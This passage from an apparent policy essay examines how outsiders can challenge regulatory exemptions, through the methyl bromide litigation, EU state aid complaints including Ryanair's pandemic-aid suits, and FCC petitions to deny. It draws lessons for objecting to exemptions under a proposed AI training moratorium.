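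NRDC could not establish how large the stocks were because EPA refused to publish the figure while a court considered a lawsuit to prevent its release. Companies bring such lawsuits to protect business information. The judges thought the stockpile was probably at least as large as the critical-use allocation for 2005, but they accepted EPA's reason for withholding the number. EPA published it in September 2006, within weeks of the ruling. American companies had held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, about 45% more than the 8,942 tonnes in dispute.

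Anyone challenging an AI exemption would probably face the same difficulty. The developer will regard its training data and computing budget as trade secrets, and a complaint about either may fail because only the developer and the deciding body have the evidence.

### A risk of 1 in 200,000

Under Article III of the US Constitution, plaintiffs in federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. An organisation can sue if one of its members could. NRDC's members had not yet been injured, but the group argued that the extra methyl bromide would thin the ozone layer and increase their risk of skin cancer. Its expert estimated that new production under the rule would cause more than ten deaths, more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer and more than 700 cataracts.

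The judges at first dismissed the case for lack of standing because the annual risk to each member was trivial. They changed their minds on rehearing. EPA's own expert had told them that an annual figure was impractical and that lifetime risk was the better measure. The manufacturers estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000, and EPA estimated 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would get skin cancer because of the rule and held that this was enough for standing.

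The court did not decide whether judges should use numbers at all, or whether any scientifically demonstrable increase in the risk of serious illness is enough, a point on which other appeals courts disagreed. It found the causal chain from increased production to more emissions, less ozone and more cancer "fairly straightforward".

### The same risk as a single catastrophe

Suppose an NGO with 500,000 members challenges the exemption for the medical model and claims a 1 in 200,000 chance that the model will kill everyone. Each member would face the same probability of harm as in the methyl bromide case, but the harm would be far worse. The expected number of victims among the members would also be the same, 2.5.

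But the court's inference does not work for a catastrophe that would strike all the members or none of them. Skin cancers occur more or less independently, so the chance that at least one of 500,000 members would get one was about 92%. With a catastrophe, the chance that even one member is harmed remains 1 in 200,000. The NGO would have standing if the ruling depended on each person's added risk, but not if it depended on the near certainty that some member would fall ill. The court mentioned both and did not say which was essential.

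If the NGO claimed a probability of 1%, its members would face 2,000 times the risk that the court accepted. The dispute would then be about proof, because there is no agreed model of how a training run leads to catastrophe, whereas both sides in the methyl bromide case relied on a model built by EPA's expert. The NGO would have to offer expert judgement about a chain of events that includes testing failures and decisions that people have not yet made, which a court could easily call conjecture.

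### Later rulings on probable harm

Later rulings have made this kind of claim harder to make. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge by Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing the AI companies, to a federal rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The judges required a substantial increase in the risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. They dismissed the case the next year. A 1 in 200,000 chance of catastrophe would probably not count as a substantial probability.

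In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that exempted small logging projects from public notice, comment and appeal. The Supreme Court held that the groups could not establish standing by showing that some of their many members would probably visit the affected forests. A group must identify a member who will be harmed, unless the activity affects all its members. This exception would help groups that oppose an AI exemption, because a catastrophe would affect all their members.

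Go Syfert's online list of rulings that cite the methyl bromide case, *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA*, includes *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), where the citation is in the dissent. The majority held that lawyers and human rights groups who feared government surveillance had no standing, because a future injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a series of possibilities. It acknowledged in a footnote that some earlier cases had accepted a "substantial risk". In 2024 the Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the rules on an abortion drug, again partly because the predicted harms were too speculative.

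These limits apply only to US federal courts. The governments that write a moratorium could open its complaint procedure to people who have suffered no harm, as the parties to the Aarhus Convention did.

### Conditions that the court would not enforce

The court held that NRDC had standing but ruled against it on the merits, without deciding whether EPA had followed the conditions set by the treaty's parties. The Clean Air Act allows EPA to exempt methyl bromide only to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol. NRDC argued that EPA therefore also had to obey the parties' decisions. Judge Randolph wrote for the court that those decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act".

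Congress had defined the Protocol as the treaty, its amendments and its formal adjustments, and both sides agreed that the decisions were none of these. If the decisions had the force of law, either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body or a treaty could change without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges preferred a reading that avoided these constitutional problems. They imagined a conservation treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think the agreement had changed American law.

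The court rejected NRDC's argument that the decisions interpreted the treaty, because the treaty contained no conditions to interpret, only an "agreement to agree" on them later. It also noted that the parties had met again after EPA's rule took effect and had not started non-compliance proceedings against the United States. It concluded that governments must enforce such commitments through negotiation.

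In a concurring opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the holding was narrow. He left open whether American courts must follow the judgment of an international tribunal that the United States has agreed to obey.

On this reasoning, an American NGO could not sue over an AI exemption merely because it broke a condition set by the Director-General. If the technical body had exempted the medical model on condition that it never left one facility, only governments could enforce that condition. Congress could solve this by writing the conditions into the law that implements the moratorium, or by requiring American agencies to apply them. The drafters could also create a tribunal to hear complaints, which would raise the question Edwards left open.

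NRDC also challenged the exemption for 2007, which relied on the same framework as the earlier rule. The D.C. Circuit rejected that petition in January 2008. None of the group's lawsuits reduced an exemption, although the exempted amounts fell throughout this period.

### The makers of methyl bromide and of its substitutes

The manufacturers of methyl bromide took EPA's side in court through an industry panel. The panel's members made or imported all the methyl bromide in the United States, according to its lawyers, Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006). The panel argued that the risk to NRDC's members was too small to give the group standing to sue, but the judges found the panel's own expert estimate of 1 in 200,000 sufficient.

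No maker of a substitute was a party to the 2006 case, although such firms would profit from fewer exemptions. A use is critical only while growers have no feasible alternative, so a firm could also weaken future requests by winning approval for its product and publishing good trial results. The committee reports each year on which substitutes regulators have approved, and it has recommended less methyl bromide where it thought an alternative would work. This route doesn't require standing to sue, and it gives the reviewers useful evidence.

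Growers elsewhere in Canada could use the fumigant chloropicrin on its own, but Prince Edward Island's government prohibited this because it feared groundwater contamination. The strawberry nursery had long used chloropicrin mixed with methyl bromide, and annual tests since 2015 had found neither chemical in the wells. The committee therefore thought chloropicrin could replace methyl bromide if the province allowed it. The province authorised a trial, but Canada still received its methyl bromide exemption for 2025.

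A company that made a substitute for methyl bromide could easily have shown injury in court, because lost sales are a more obvious harm than a small risk of cancer. Its suit might still have failed. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit ruled that an association of firms selling advanced waste treatment could not sue for stricter rules on hazardous waste, because Congress had not passed the law to protect those firms' sales.

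## EU state aid: rivals and NGOs against exceptions to a general ban

European Union law on subsidies protects competition, unlike the American law on methyl bromide, so competitors have the strongest claim of any outsiders to a hearing. Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans state aid, which is public support that favours particular firms or products, distorts competition and affects trade between member states.

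Article 107(2) exempts some aid from the ban, such as compensation for damage from natural disasters and other exceptional events. Article 107(3) lists other aid that the European Commission may approve, including aid "to remedy a serious disturbance in the economy". Governments apply to the Commission for permission to support a company.

### Two stages, and a way round both

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2015/1589* (2015) sets out the procedure. A government must notify the Commission of planned aid and may not pay it before approval. The Commission then has two months from the day it has a complete file to carry out a preliminary examination. It approves the aid if it has no doubts that the aid qualifies for an exception, and otherwise must open a formal investigation.

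If the Commission misses the two-month deadline, the aid counts as approved, but the Commission still has 15 working days to act after the government gives notice that it will go ahead. The earlier draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website had a similar rule for medium-sized training runs.

Outsiders have no right to comment during the preliminary examination. In a formal investigation, the Commission sets out its doubts and invites comments, normally due within a month. Companies that fear retaliation can ask it to hide their names from the government concerned. If the investigation stalls, the Commission can demand market information from other firms and fine them up to 1% of annual turnover for false answers, but it can question the company receiving the aid only if the government agrees. The Commission tries to finish within 18 months, then approves the aid, approves it with conditions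 or prohibits it.

Some aid goes through neither stage. The Commission's block exemption regulations declare certain categories of aid lawful in advance, such as some support for research, training and small firms. A government that meets the conditions can pay the aid without notifying the Commission. An outsider then has no individual approval to contest and can only argue that the payment falls outside the category. Quarantine uses of methyl bromide were exempt from individual review in much the same way.

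### The interested-party test

Only an "interested party" can file a formal complaint or submit comments in an investigation. The Regulation defines the term as any member state, person, company or association "whose interests might be affected by the granting of aid", and names the recipient, competitors and trade associations as examples.

Complainants must show that the aid is likely to have a "specific effect" on their situation, according to the European Commission's *State Aid Complaint form*, a page of guidance for complainants. This narrows a definition of who can complain that otherwise looks broad. Complainants need not be competitors, but the form itself asks them to explain how the aid affects their competitive position. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, examined this wording, and the Commission responded with examples of non-competitors that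 it had accepted.

Two complaints about state aid failed because the complainants were not interested parties. A group of French fishermen's associations, including a cooperative called CAPA, objected to aid for six offshore wind farms, which they said would damage their interests. The Commission rejected CAPA's complaint because CAPA was not an interested party, and the EU's General Court agreed in September 2021, according to Lexxion's *Is Anyone who is Affected by State Aid an "Interested Party"*. Soon after Lionel Messi left Barcelona for Paris Saint-Germain, someone identified only as PBL complained that the French football club had received illegal aid. Lexxion's *Who is interested party that can challenge a Commission decision* reports that this complaint failed for the same reason.

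The fishermen's case is the more troubling of the two, because they worked in the waters where the wind farms would stand and still could not establish an interest in the subsidy. Under the same test, a rival AI developer could easily contest the exemption for the medical model. The patients' organisation would have to show a specific effect on its members. The university researcher, who merely thinks the model is dangerous, would probably fail.

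### What a rival can do

A rival must use a set form to complain to the Commission about aid that a government never notified or a company's misuse of approved aid. The Commission acknowledges the complaint within 15 working days, asks for any missing information and treats the complaint as withdrawn if the rival doesn't reply in time. It treats submissions that don't meet the conditions for a formal complaint as general market information, which it may use or ignore. Under its code of best practice, the Commission can also rank complaints, for example by the scale of the suspected breach or the size of the recipient, and postpone the less urgent ones.

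The Commission must examine a valid complaint "without undue delay", but the deadlines for notified aid do not apply. The complainant can also go to a national court, which can stop an unnotified payment, order repayment or award damages. If the Commission prohibits unlawful aid, it must normally order the government to recover the money with interest, and it has ten years to do so. It can also revoke an approval that rested on incorrect information. An engineer who knew that a company had falsified its application could prompt the Commission to do this, even without standing to complain, because the Commission may act on information from any source.

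Once the Commission has approved aid, a rival that objects to the approval itself must sue in the EU's courts. The General Court hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. Because the Commission addresses its decision to the government, a competitor can contest the merits only if the decision concerns it directly and individually. In practice, the competitor usually has to show that the aid substantially harms its position in the market, which many competitors cannot do.

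A competitor that fails this test can still bring a narrower case, as an interested party, to protect its right to comment. Interested parties can comment only in a formal investigation, so they lose that right if the Commission approves the aid after the preliminary examination. The competitor must show that the Commission had, or should have had, serious doubts that called for an investigation.

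Arguing that the Commission should have opened a formal investigation is easier than contesting the merits because the challenger does not have to prove that the aid was unlawful. A gap in the Commission's analysis or an important question left open may be enough. Judges also give the Commission wide discretion in economic assessments, but it has no discretion to skip the investigation when doubts remain. However, a successful challenger wins only a new examination, after which the Commission may approve the same aid again.

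The narrow ground would suit disputes over AI exemptions well. An NGO could hardly prove that the medical model would cause a catastrophe, but it might well prove that nobody had tested the model's knowledge of toxic chemicals before the technical body approved it. Such a complaint would raise a specific question, which the body could answer in weeks.

### Ryanair against pandemic aid

Ryanair, Europe's largest airline by passenger numbers, has used these rights most persistently. When Covid-19 grounded most flights in 2020, governments supported their national airlines with loans, guarantees and new capital. Linklaters' *First judgments in the Ryanair State aid appeals* counts 48 state aid cases in aviation that year, a record and almost 350% more than in 2019. Ryanair filed more than two dozen challenges, according to The Irish Times' *Ryanair wins EU court fight over pandemic aid for Air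 France-KLM* (2023). Some of these concerned aid approved after 2020.

Ryanair's broadest argument was that governments had discriminated by helping only their own flag carriers, although other airlines had suffered as much. The judges generally rejected it, pointing out in the early cases that a state has finite resources and need not rescue everyone. Ryanair did better with objections to particular steps in the Commission's reasoning. The General Court decided ten Ryanair cases in the first half of 2021, according to Lexxion's *The Problem of Multiple Awards of Aid to the Undertaking*. It dismissed seven and annulled three approvals because the Commission had not explained them adequately.

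Several of the later cases changed direction more than once:

| Recipient and aid | First ruling by the General Court | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| KLM, €3.4bn | Annulled approval, May 2021 | Commission approved again in 2021; court annulled again, February 2024; Commission approved a third time |
| TAP, €1.2bn | Annulled approval, May 2021 | Commission approved again, July 2021; Ryanair lost, February 2025, and appealed |
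| Condor, €144m | Annulled approval, June 2021 | Commission approved again, July 2021; Ryanair lost, June 2025 |
| Finnair, new share capital | Dismissed Ryanair's case, June 2022 | Ryanair lost its appeal |
| Lufthansa, €6bn | Annulled approval, May 2023 | Court of Justice upheld the annulment, April 2026 |
| Italian airlines, €130m | Annulled approval, May 2023 | Court of Justice set the ruling aside, January 2025; Ryanair lost, July 2026 |
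| Air France, €7bn and €4bn | Annulled both approvals, December 2023 | Commission approved the €7bn again |
| TAP, €2.55bn restructuring | Dismissed Ryanair's case, December 2025 | |

Ryanair has lost most of its known appeals to the Court of Justice. Cuatrecasas' *Turbulence in Ryanair's battle against state aid to airlines* (2024) reports that the first final judgments, in September 2023, upheld Danish and Swedish aid to the Scandinavian airline SAS, and that two further rulings also went against Ryanair. Foo's *Ryanair loses final appeal against Austrian Airlines loan* reports that in July 2024 it lost its challenge to a €150 million loan to Austrian Airlines.

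The 2025 Condor ruling shows that even the narrow ground can be hard to win on. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced that Ryanair had shown neither that the approval concerned it individually nor that there were doubts that should have led to a formal investigation, as RTTNews' *General Court Dismisses Ryanair's Action Against Approval Of COVID-19 Aid* (2025) reported. The first annulment had allowed the Commission to correct its reasoning, and the challenge to the corrected decision failed.

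### The Lufthansa case

Ryanair's largest final victory concerned the German government's €6 billion rescue of Lufthansa. Germany notified the Commission of the plan on 12 June 2020, and the Commission approved it 13 days later without a formal investigation. Ryanair and Condor both sued, and in May 2023 the General Court found several errors, any one of which would have justified annulment.

Lufthansa appealed. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the Commission's decision* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that the higher court overturned most of the lower court's findings but still upheld the annulment. Part of the rescue was a €1 billion investment that Germany could convert into Lufthansa shares. The Commission had accepted a method for pricing those shares that broke its own temporary rules for pandemic aid, and that error alone was enough to annul its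 decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed with the General Court on five other points, including Lufthansa's power at certain airports and its ability to borrow on the markets. It said the General Court had examined the Commission's economic assessment too strictly, because in complex economic matters a court may look only for "a manifest error of assessment" and may not replace the Commission's view with its own.

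A court reviewing an AI exemption would probably defer in the same way on whether a model is safe. Ryanair won because the Commission had published a specific rule about share prices and then didn't follow it. MIRI's draft would give a challenger no comparable rule to cite. If the drafters want outside review to work, they could require a named set of tests before any exemption takes effect.

### Years of litigation, and little sign of repayment

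Ryanair got its first rulings within about a year of the approvals, but final rulings took much longer. The Lufthansa case ended five years and ten months after the approval, and the courts were still issuing judgments in July 2026 on the scheme Italy had notified in October 2020.

The airlines could use the aid while the lawsuits were pending, because a lawsuit does not normally suspend an approval. When Ryanair won its first cases in 2021, the judges did not order repayment but let the Commission re-examine the aid, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ryanair notches first court wins in fights against EU Covid-19 aid*. Air France-KLM says it had repaid the Dutch aid by June 2022 and the French aid by April 2023, according to ch-aviation's *Brussels reapproves Air France-KLM state aid, outwits court*. Judges annulled the approval of KLM's aid for the second time about 20 months after the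 airline had repaid it. The litigation was still going in March 2026, when an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that it reject Air France-KLM's appeal, according to MLex's *Air France-KLM should lose Covid state aid appeal, EU court opinion says* (2026).

In the other cases, Ryanair complained that the Commission had not recovered aid after the annulments of May 2023, as ch-aviation's *Ryanair loses Alitalia, Brussels Airlines aid challenges* reports. Ryanair is a partisan source, but after the April 2026 judgment it was still calling on Lufthansa to return €200 million in benefits, according to Deccan Herald's *Lufthansa loses appeal in state aid dispute with Ryanair*.

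This limits the harm rivals can do by using the procedure to delay a competitor, but it also makes the procedure poor at prevention. A government can reclaim a subsidy with interest years later, but an annulment cannot undo a finished training run once other people have copied the model. A review of an AI exemption would have to start before training, or the reviewers would need the power to pause a run, with a short deadline to keep rivals from exploiting the pause.

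### Rivals on both sides

Ryanair sues over state aid out of self-interest, and has also faced claims that it received aid itself. According to Ryanair's *20F Statement 2026* (2026), a filing for investors, the Commission found that deals with 11 airports, including Pau and Klagenfurt, had given the airline state aid, and ordered it to repay a total of about €55 million. The Commission later withdrew its finding on Cagliari, and the General Court overturned the one on Zweibrücken. The Commission cleared Ryanair's agreements with 13 other airports. Lufthansa sued over Ryanair's terms at Frankfurt Hahn airport in 2006 and withdrew the case only in 2025.

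A complaint made for commercial reasons can still be valuable. The Commission had misapplied its own pricing rule, and an airline had the money and expertise to notice. Ryanair, however, challenged aid because it threatened Ryanair's business. Rival AI developers would likewise examine exemptions for competing products closely, but they would have little reason to contest an exemption that benefited the whole industry.

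### NGOs and the nuclear plant

The interested-party test excluded most people who objected to aid on environmental grounds. In 2015 the Austrian NGOs Oekobuero and GLOBAL 2000 complained about this to the Aarhus Committee after the Commission approved aid for a new nuclear power plant. On 17 March 2021, in case C/2015/128, the Committee found the EU in breach because the public had no way to challenge state aid decisions that violated environmental law. It recommended that the EU change its legislation to provide one.

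McGlone argued in *State aids and access to justice* that the lack of accountability breached international law. In a 2023 communication setting out its options, the European Commission emphasised the need for fast and effective control of state aid and warned that slow control could delay green investment. It consulted in 2024 and early 2025. On 12 May 2025, ten years after the complaint, it adopted an internal review procedure for state aid similar to the one in the Aarhus Regulation.

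The conditions are in the European Commission's *State aid* (2025), a presentation to national officials:

- The NGO must meet the criteria in the code of best practice and use a compulsory form.
- The request must concern a final decision that closed a formal investigation by approving aid, with or without conditions.
- The NGO must show that the aided activity breaches EU environmental law, or that some feature of the aid inseparable from its purpose does.
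- It must apply within eight weeks of the decision's publication.
- The Commission must reply within 16 weeks of the end of that period, or 22 if it has good reason.
- The NGO can contest the reply in the EU's courts.

When governments notify aid, they must now also confirm that neither the activity nor any inseparable feature of the aid breaches environmental law. This confirmation may matter as much as the review itself, because it gives an NGO a specific official statement to disprove.

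The Meeting of the Parties accepted on 20 November 2025 that the EU now complied with the Convention. The reform is still narrow. Members of the public can use it only through an eligible NGO. CMS's *EU introduces new mechanism for NGOs to request Commission review* explains that it does not cover aid under Article 107(2), such as disaster compensation. It also applies only after a formal investigation, so it excludes every approval that the Commission gives at the preliminary stage. An NGO could not have used it to challenge the Lufthansa rescue, even if the NGO had found an environmental breach.

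The test of an inseparable feature could exclude more complaints. The Commission's examples include operating licences for wind farms, which judges treated as legally separate from the operating subsidy. An NGO that objects to a licence must challenge it in a national court. If a moratorium used a similar test, the deciding body could consider a complaint that the medical model might help someone make a weapon, but refer a complaint about misuse of patient records to a privacy regulator. That would keep the caseload down, but only if the privacy regulator had power to act.

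Freshfields' *Green goals, red tape* expects the review to be limited to whether the Commission carried out its first assessment correctly. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, a scholarly article on these reforms, places the EU's response to the Committee "between compliance and control". That seems fair, because the Commission has allowed NGOs to request a review at the stage where it has already investigated most thoroughly and they are least likely to find something it missed.

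Few decisions can have qualified for review so far. For notified aid, the procedure covers only cases in which governments could confirm compliance with environmental law, which has been possible only since 13 August 2025. If a government notified a plan that day and the Commission examined it for two months and then investigated it for 18, the decision would come in April 2027. The NGO's eight weeks would begin when the Commission published it.

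## Petitions to deny US communications licences: the rules and their abuse

In American communications law, outsiders get their main chance to object before the decision, whereas in most of the state aid cases it came afterwards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private users of radio frequencies, including broadcasters, mobile phone companies and satellite operators. Under the Communications Act of 1934, it may grant a licence only if doing so serves the public interest. Section 309(d) of the Act lets outsiders file a petition to deny, which asks the FCC to refuse an application.

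### What a petition must contain

Only a "party in interest" can file a petition to deny. The petition must state specific facts that establish this interest and make a plausible initial case that the licence would harm the public interest. Someone with personal knowledge of the facts must swear to them in an affidavit, unless the FCC can take them as known. *KGMO Radio-Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, a court ruling on such a petition, quotes these requirements from the Communications Act, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) repeats them for wireless licences. A petitioner with only a suspicion or a newspaper report will therefore struggle.

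Outsiders can petition until the day before the FCC grants the licence, unless the FCC sets a shorter period. The shorter period must normally last at least 30 days after the public notice of the application, but it is only ten days for licences sold at auction. The applicant can reply with its own sworn facts.

The FCC then applies a two-step test, which the D.C. Circuit set out in *Astroline Communications v. FCC* (1988). It first asks whether the licence would be against the public interest if everything in the affidavits were true. If so, it asks whether the whole file, including the applicant's reply, leaves a "substantial and material question of fact". If the petition passes both steps, the FCC holds a hearing. Otherwise it can deny the petition without one, but it must give reasons that address every substantial issue the petitioner raised.

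Suppose the researcher objecting to the medical model had worked for the company and swore that its safety tests had left out toxic chemicals. The technical body would first ask whether such a gap would make the exemption unsafe. It would then ask whether the facts were still in credible dispute. If the company produced the missing results, the matter would end, but if the researcher credibly disputed them, there would be a hearing. This second question resembles the one Ryanair used in Europe, whether the Commission should have had serious doubts. Neither system requires the challenger to prove at the outset that the decision was wrong.

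### A competitor's right to sue

The Supreme Court gave competitors standing in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). A newspaper, the Telegraph Herald, had applied to build a radio station in Dubuque, Iowa. Sanders Brothers, which owned a station across the Mississippi, objected that the town didn't have enough advertising to support both. The FCC licensed the newspaper anyway, and Sanders Brothers appealed.

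The Supreme Court held that the FCC did not have to protect a station from competition, so financial injury to a rival was not in itself a reason to refuse a licence. But the Act gave a right of appeal to anyone whose interests the decision harmed. The Court thought Congress might have done this because a financially injured competitor might be "the only person having a sufficient interest" to point out the FCC's legal errors to a court.

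Sanders Brothers' lost revenue therefore gave it the right to sue but not a ground for winning, and the newspaper kept its licence. A moratorium could usefully follow the same rule. The deciding body could let a rival AI company complain about an exemption because it would lose customers, but consider only its arguments about safety. The EU's state aid rules treat harm to competitors as one of the reasons to object to aid, so they cannot separate the right to complain from the merits of the complaint as clearly.

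### The listeners of WLBT

For the next quarter-century the FCC accepted objections from people with an economic interest or a complaint about radio interference, but not from ordinary listeners, because it held that it represented them itself. A dispute over the licence of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, tested that view.

Black people made up about 45% of the population in WLBT's main service area. Since the 1950s viewers had complained that the station cut or ignored programmes about civil rights while it broadcast the case for segregation. Its licence was due for renewal in 1964. The Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, organised volunteers to watch and take notes on a week of the station's output. The church and two local civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, then petitioned the FCC to deny the renewal.

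The FCC decided in 1965 that the petitioners lacked standing. It took their allegations seriously enough to renew the licence for one year instead of the usual three, but it held no hearing. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger wrote that experience no longer supported the assumption that the FCC could adequately protect listeners' interests by itself. The court ruled that responsible representatives of the audience could object and that the FCC had to hold a hearing.

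The FCC had warned that it would be overwhelmed. Burger answered that such fears "are rarely borne out", because taking part in a case is expensive. He also let the FCC decide which community representatives to admit and how many. A body that expected hundreds of objections to one AI exemption could likewise limit who takes part, for example by hearing one organisation on behalf of many.

The church had won standing, but after the hearing the FCC's examiner still recommended renewal, and in 1968 the FCC gave WLBT a full three-year licence. The church appealed again. In 1969 the court found that the examiner had wrongly put the burden of proof on the petitioners, and it criticised a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee". It judged the proceedings beyond repair, cancelled the renewal itself and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group took over the station in 1971, and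 the contest for a permanent licence lasted most of the decade.

The petitioners won, but the original owner kept broadcasting for seven years after they filed. The case is the clearest example so far of what outsiders can do about regulatory capture. Both the examiner and the commissioners had a thorough record of the station's conduct and still favoured the licensee. The petitioners succeeded because they could take the agency to court, which overruled it twice. A right to complain only to the body that made the decision, such as a technical body that grants exemptions, would have left them with the 1968 decision in the licensee's favour.

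Standing did not guarantee later groups a hearing. When community leaders in Washington, D.C., challenged the renewal of television station WMAL's licence, the FCC rejected their challenge without a hearing, and in *Stone v. FCC* (1972) the D.C. Circuit agreed that their allegations were too general. The United Church of Christ had a log of WLBT's broadcasts, which was the kind of evidence the Act required. Anyone with a television could collect such evidence, but outsiders have no comparable way to observe an AI training run.

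### A petition filed after midnight

The FCC has since borrowed much of its test for standing from the federal courts, so a petitioner must show injury, cause and remedy, as NRDC had to. The FCC applied this test strictly in *Star Wireless, LLC* (2013).

Star Wireless won four licences in a 2002 auction. After long proceedings over its conduct in the auction, the FCC published its application on 9 April 2010 and set a deadline of 19 April for petitions. Warren Havens, a frequent litigant before the FCC, and five organisations connected with him tried to file online ten minutes before midnight on the last day. They said the system failed, and emailed the petition shortly after midnight. The FCC refused to excuse the delay because Havens had missed earlier deadlines in similar ways.

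The FCC also found that the petitioners had no standing, since none of them had taken part in the auction. They argued that the case might set a precedent against them in another dispute, and that two of them held licences in one of the same markets and might compete with Star. The FCC answered that broad claims about possible competition were not enough. As an additional ground, it considered the petitioners' arguments on the merits and rejected them.

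The FCC issued its decision on 16 January 2013, 33 months after the petition. It also told staff to process Star's application, which was therefore still pending. The FCC had three reasons to reject the petition, one of which it could have checked from the date alone. Entry conditions save time only if officials apply them promptly, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so.

### Strike petitions

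A strike petition is one filed mainly to delay a competitor. Federal law made such delays particularly easy between 1952 and 1960. When the FCC granted a licence without a hearing, a party in interest had 30 days to protest, and the protest usually suspended the licence until the FCC held a hearing. Existing stations used these protests to keep new ones off the air. Congress gave the FCC more power to reject weak protests in 1956. In 1960 Congress replaced the procedure with the present petition to deny, which is filed before the grant and doesn't automatically lead to a hearing.

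Competitors could still cause delay, sometimes by filing a rival application for a frequency they did not intend to use. In one FCC case, an application from a company called SBC threatened to hold up a new radio station in Greenwood. The FCC ordered an inquiry into whether delay was the "principal or incidental purpose" of the application, and included two existing licensees, Grenco and Radio Greenwood, because they had allegedly supported SBC. SBC then withdrew, which would have ended the inquiry, but in March 1971 the FCC sent Grenco's and Radio Greenwood's licence renewals to a hearing on the same question.

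This was a serious deterrent, because a station that tried to keep a competitor off the air could lose its own licence. If an AI company filed a dishonest complaint, the body deciding on exemptions could likewise count it against the company's own applications, but an NGO with no application pending would have nothing comparable to lose.

For petitions, as opposed to applications, the FCC later used a more forgiving test. In *Radio Carrollton* (1978) it looked for evidence that the petitioner's main aim was to obstruct, and listed what would count:

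- statements by the petitioner's officers that admit the purpose
- withholding information relevant to the dispute
- allegations with no reasonable basis
- an economic motive for delay
- other conduct by the petitioner

A commercial motive alone does not make a petition abusive, which is consistent with *Sanders Brothers*. Almost every competitor gains from delay, so a rule against economic motives would exclude the people the Supreme Court expected to find the errors. The difficulty is that officials have to establish intent. In November 1977 the FCC made final a ruling that two men, Hudson Millar and Jerdan Bullard, had engaged in strike conduct over a permit application made about 11 years earlier, in 1966, according to an opinion by Judge McGowan of the D.C. Circuit. The men then appealed to the court.

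### Payment for going away

Some objectors wanted money instead of delay. An applicant who needs a licence quickly may find it cheaper to pay a petitioner to withdraw than to spend a year answering the petition. But a ban on all payments would also hurt people with good reasons to settle. In 1969 local Black organisations withdrew their petition against KTAL, a television station in Texarkana, after the station promised to improve its service. The station also agreed to pay about $15,000 towards the expenses of the United Church of Christ, which had helped them. The FCC refused to allow the payment, partly because it feared encouraging more petitions. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not ban such reimbursements outright.

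Since 1989, the FCC has barred anyone who withdraws a petition against a broadcast application from receiving more than the "legitimate and prudent expenses" of pursuing it. The petitioner must ask the FCC to approve the withdrawal, hand over any written agreement, and certify what it has received, with an itemised account of its expenses. Both sides can still agree on changes to a station's programmes or hiring, as at KTAL, but the petitioner cannot take a fee for carrying them out, so the station cannot get around the limit by hiring its critic as a consultant. The FCC also prohibits payments beyond expenses for not filing a petition.

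Rival applicants could also use the process to seek settlements. Garden State Broadcasting applied for the frequency of WWOR, a television station in New Jersey, when WWOR's licence came up for renewal. The FCC concluded that Garden State had applied in order to extract a settlement and rejected its application, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1993. In 1996 Congress barred the FCC from considering rival applicants when it decides on a renewal.

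There is little evidence about how well these measures work. The cap should work well against people who file for money, since it leaves them no profit and requires them to disclose the deal. It cannot work against a rival that files to cause delay, because that rival does not want to settle. The strike test is aimed at such rivals, but a finding made years later does not restore the time the applicant lost. Complaints about obstruction have continued. In January 2026 TechFreedom (2026), a Washington think tank, was still asking the FCC for more rules to limit petitions to deny.

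A moratorium could easily adopt the cap. An AI company with a large contract waiting on an exemption would pay a great deal to get an objection withdrawn, and without the cap people would always suspect a safety NGO that settled of having objected for the money.

### Fewer decisions to object to, August 2025

An FCC order from August 2025 deals with delay in another way, by reducing the number of changes for which satellite operators need prior approval (Federal Register, 2025). The commissioners approved it 3–0. The rules on petitions stayed the same, but outsiders had fewer applications to petition against.

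The main change concerned earth stations, the ground antennas that communicate with satellites. Under the old streamlined procedure, an operator that wanted to connect an antenna to another satellite had to apply, and the application counted as granted 35 days after public notice. Under the new procedure, the operator files a notice certifying that it meets certain conditions, pays a fee and starts at once. FCC staff have 15 days to remove the satellite from the licence if the conditions are not met. Competitors can still report interference, but they no longer have a formal opportunity to object before the operator starts.

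Operators of satellites in lower orbits can also change antennas, sensors or electronics after giving 60 days' notice, as long as the change does not increase interference or the risk of collision. Staff decide whether to publish the notice and invite comments from outsiders.

CTIA, which represents mobile phone companies, wanted the FCC's satellite licensing reforms to exclude frequencies that satellites share with 5G networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* (2025). Amazon's satellite division called CTIA's concerns speculative, and the FCC included the shared frequencies.

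One part of the order lets parties to a contested application discuss it privately with FCC staff, which they previously could not do, as long as they disclose the conversation. This helps outsiders who want to explain a technical objection, but it probably helps applicants with permanent offices in Washington more.

### Part 100, July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the FCC went further and adopted a new set of satellite licensing rules, called Part 100, to replace the old Part 25. The order, the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), changes the position of objectors directly:

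| | Part 25 | Part 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object after public notice | 30 days | 15 days, or 30 where the Act requires it |
| Time for the applicant and others to respond | 10 days | 10 days |
| Time to reply to the responses | 5 days, for petitioners only | 5 days, for anyone who filed in the first period |
| Sworn affidavit | Required | Required only where the Act demands it |
| Informal objections | Accepted, even months late | Abolished; late filers need permission |
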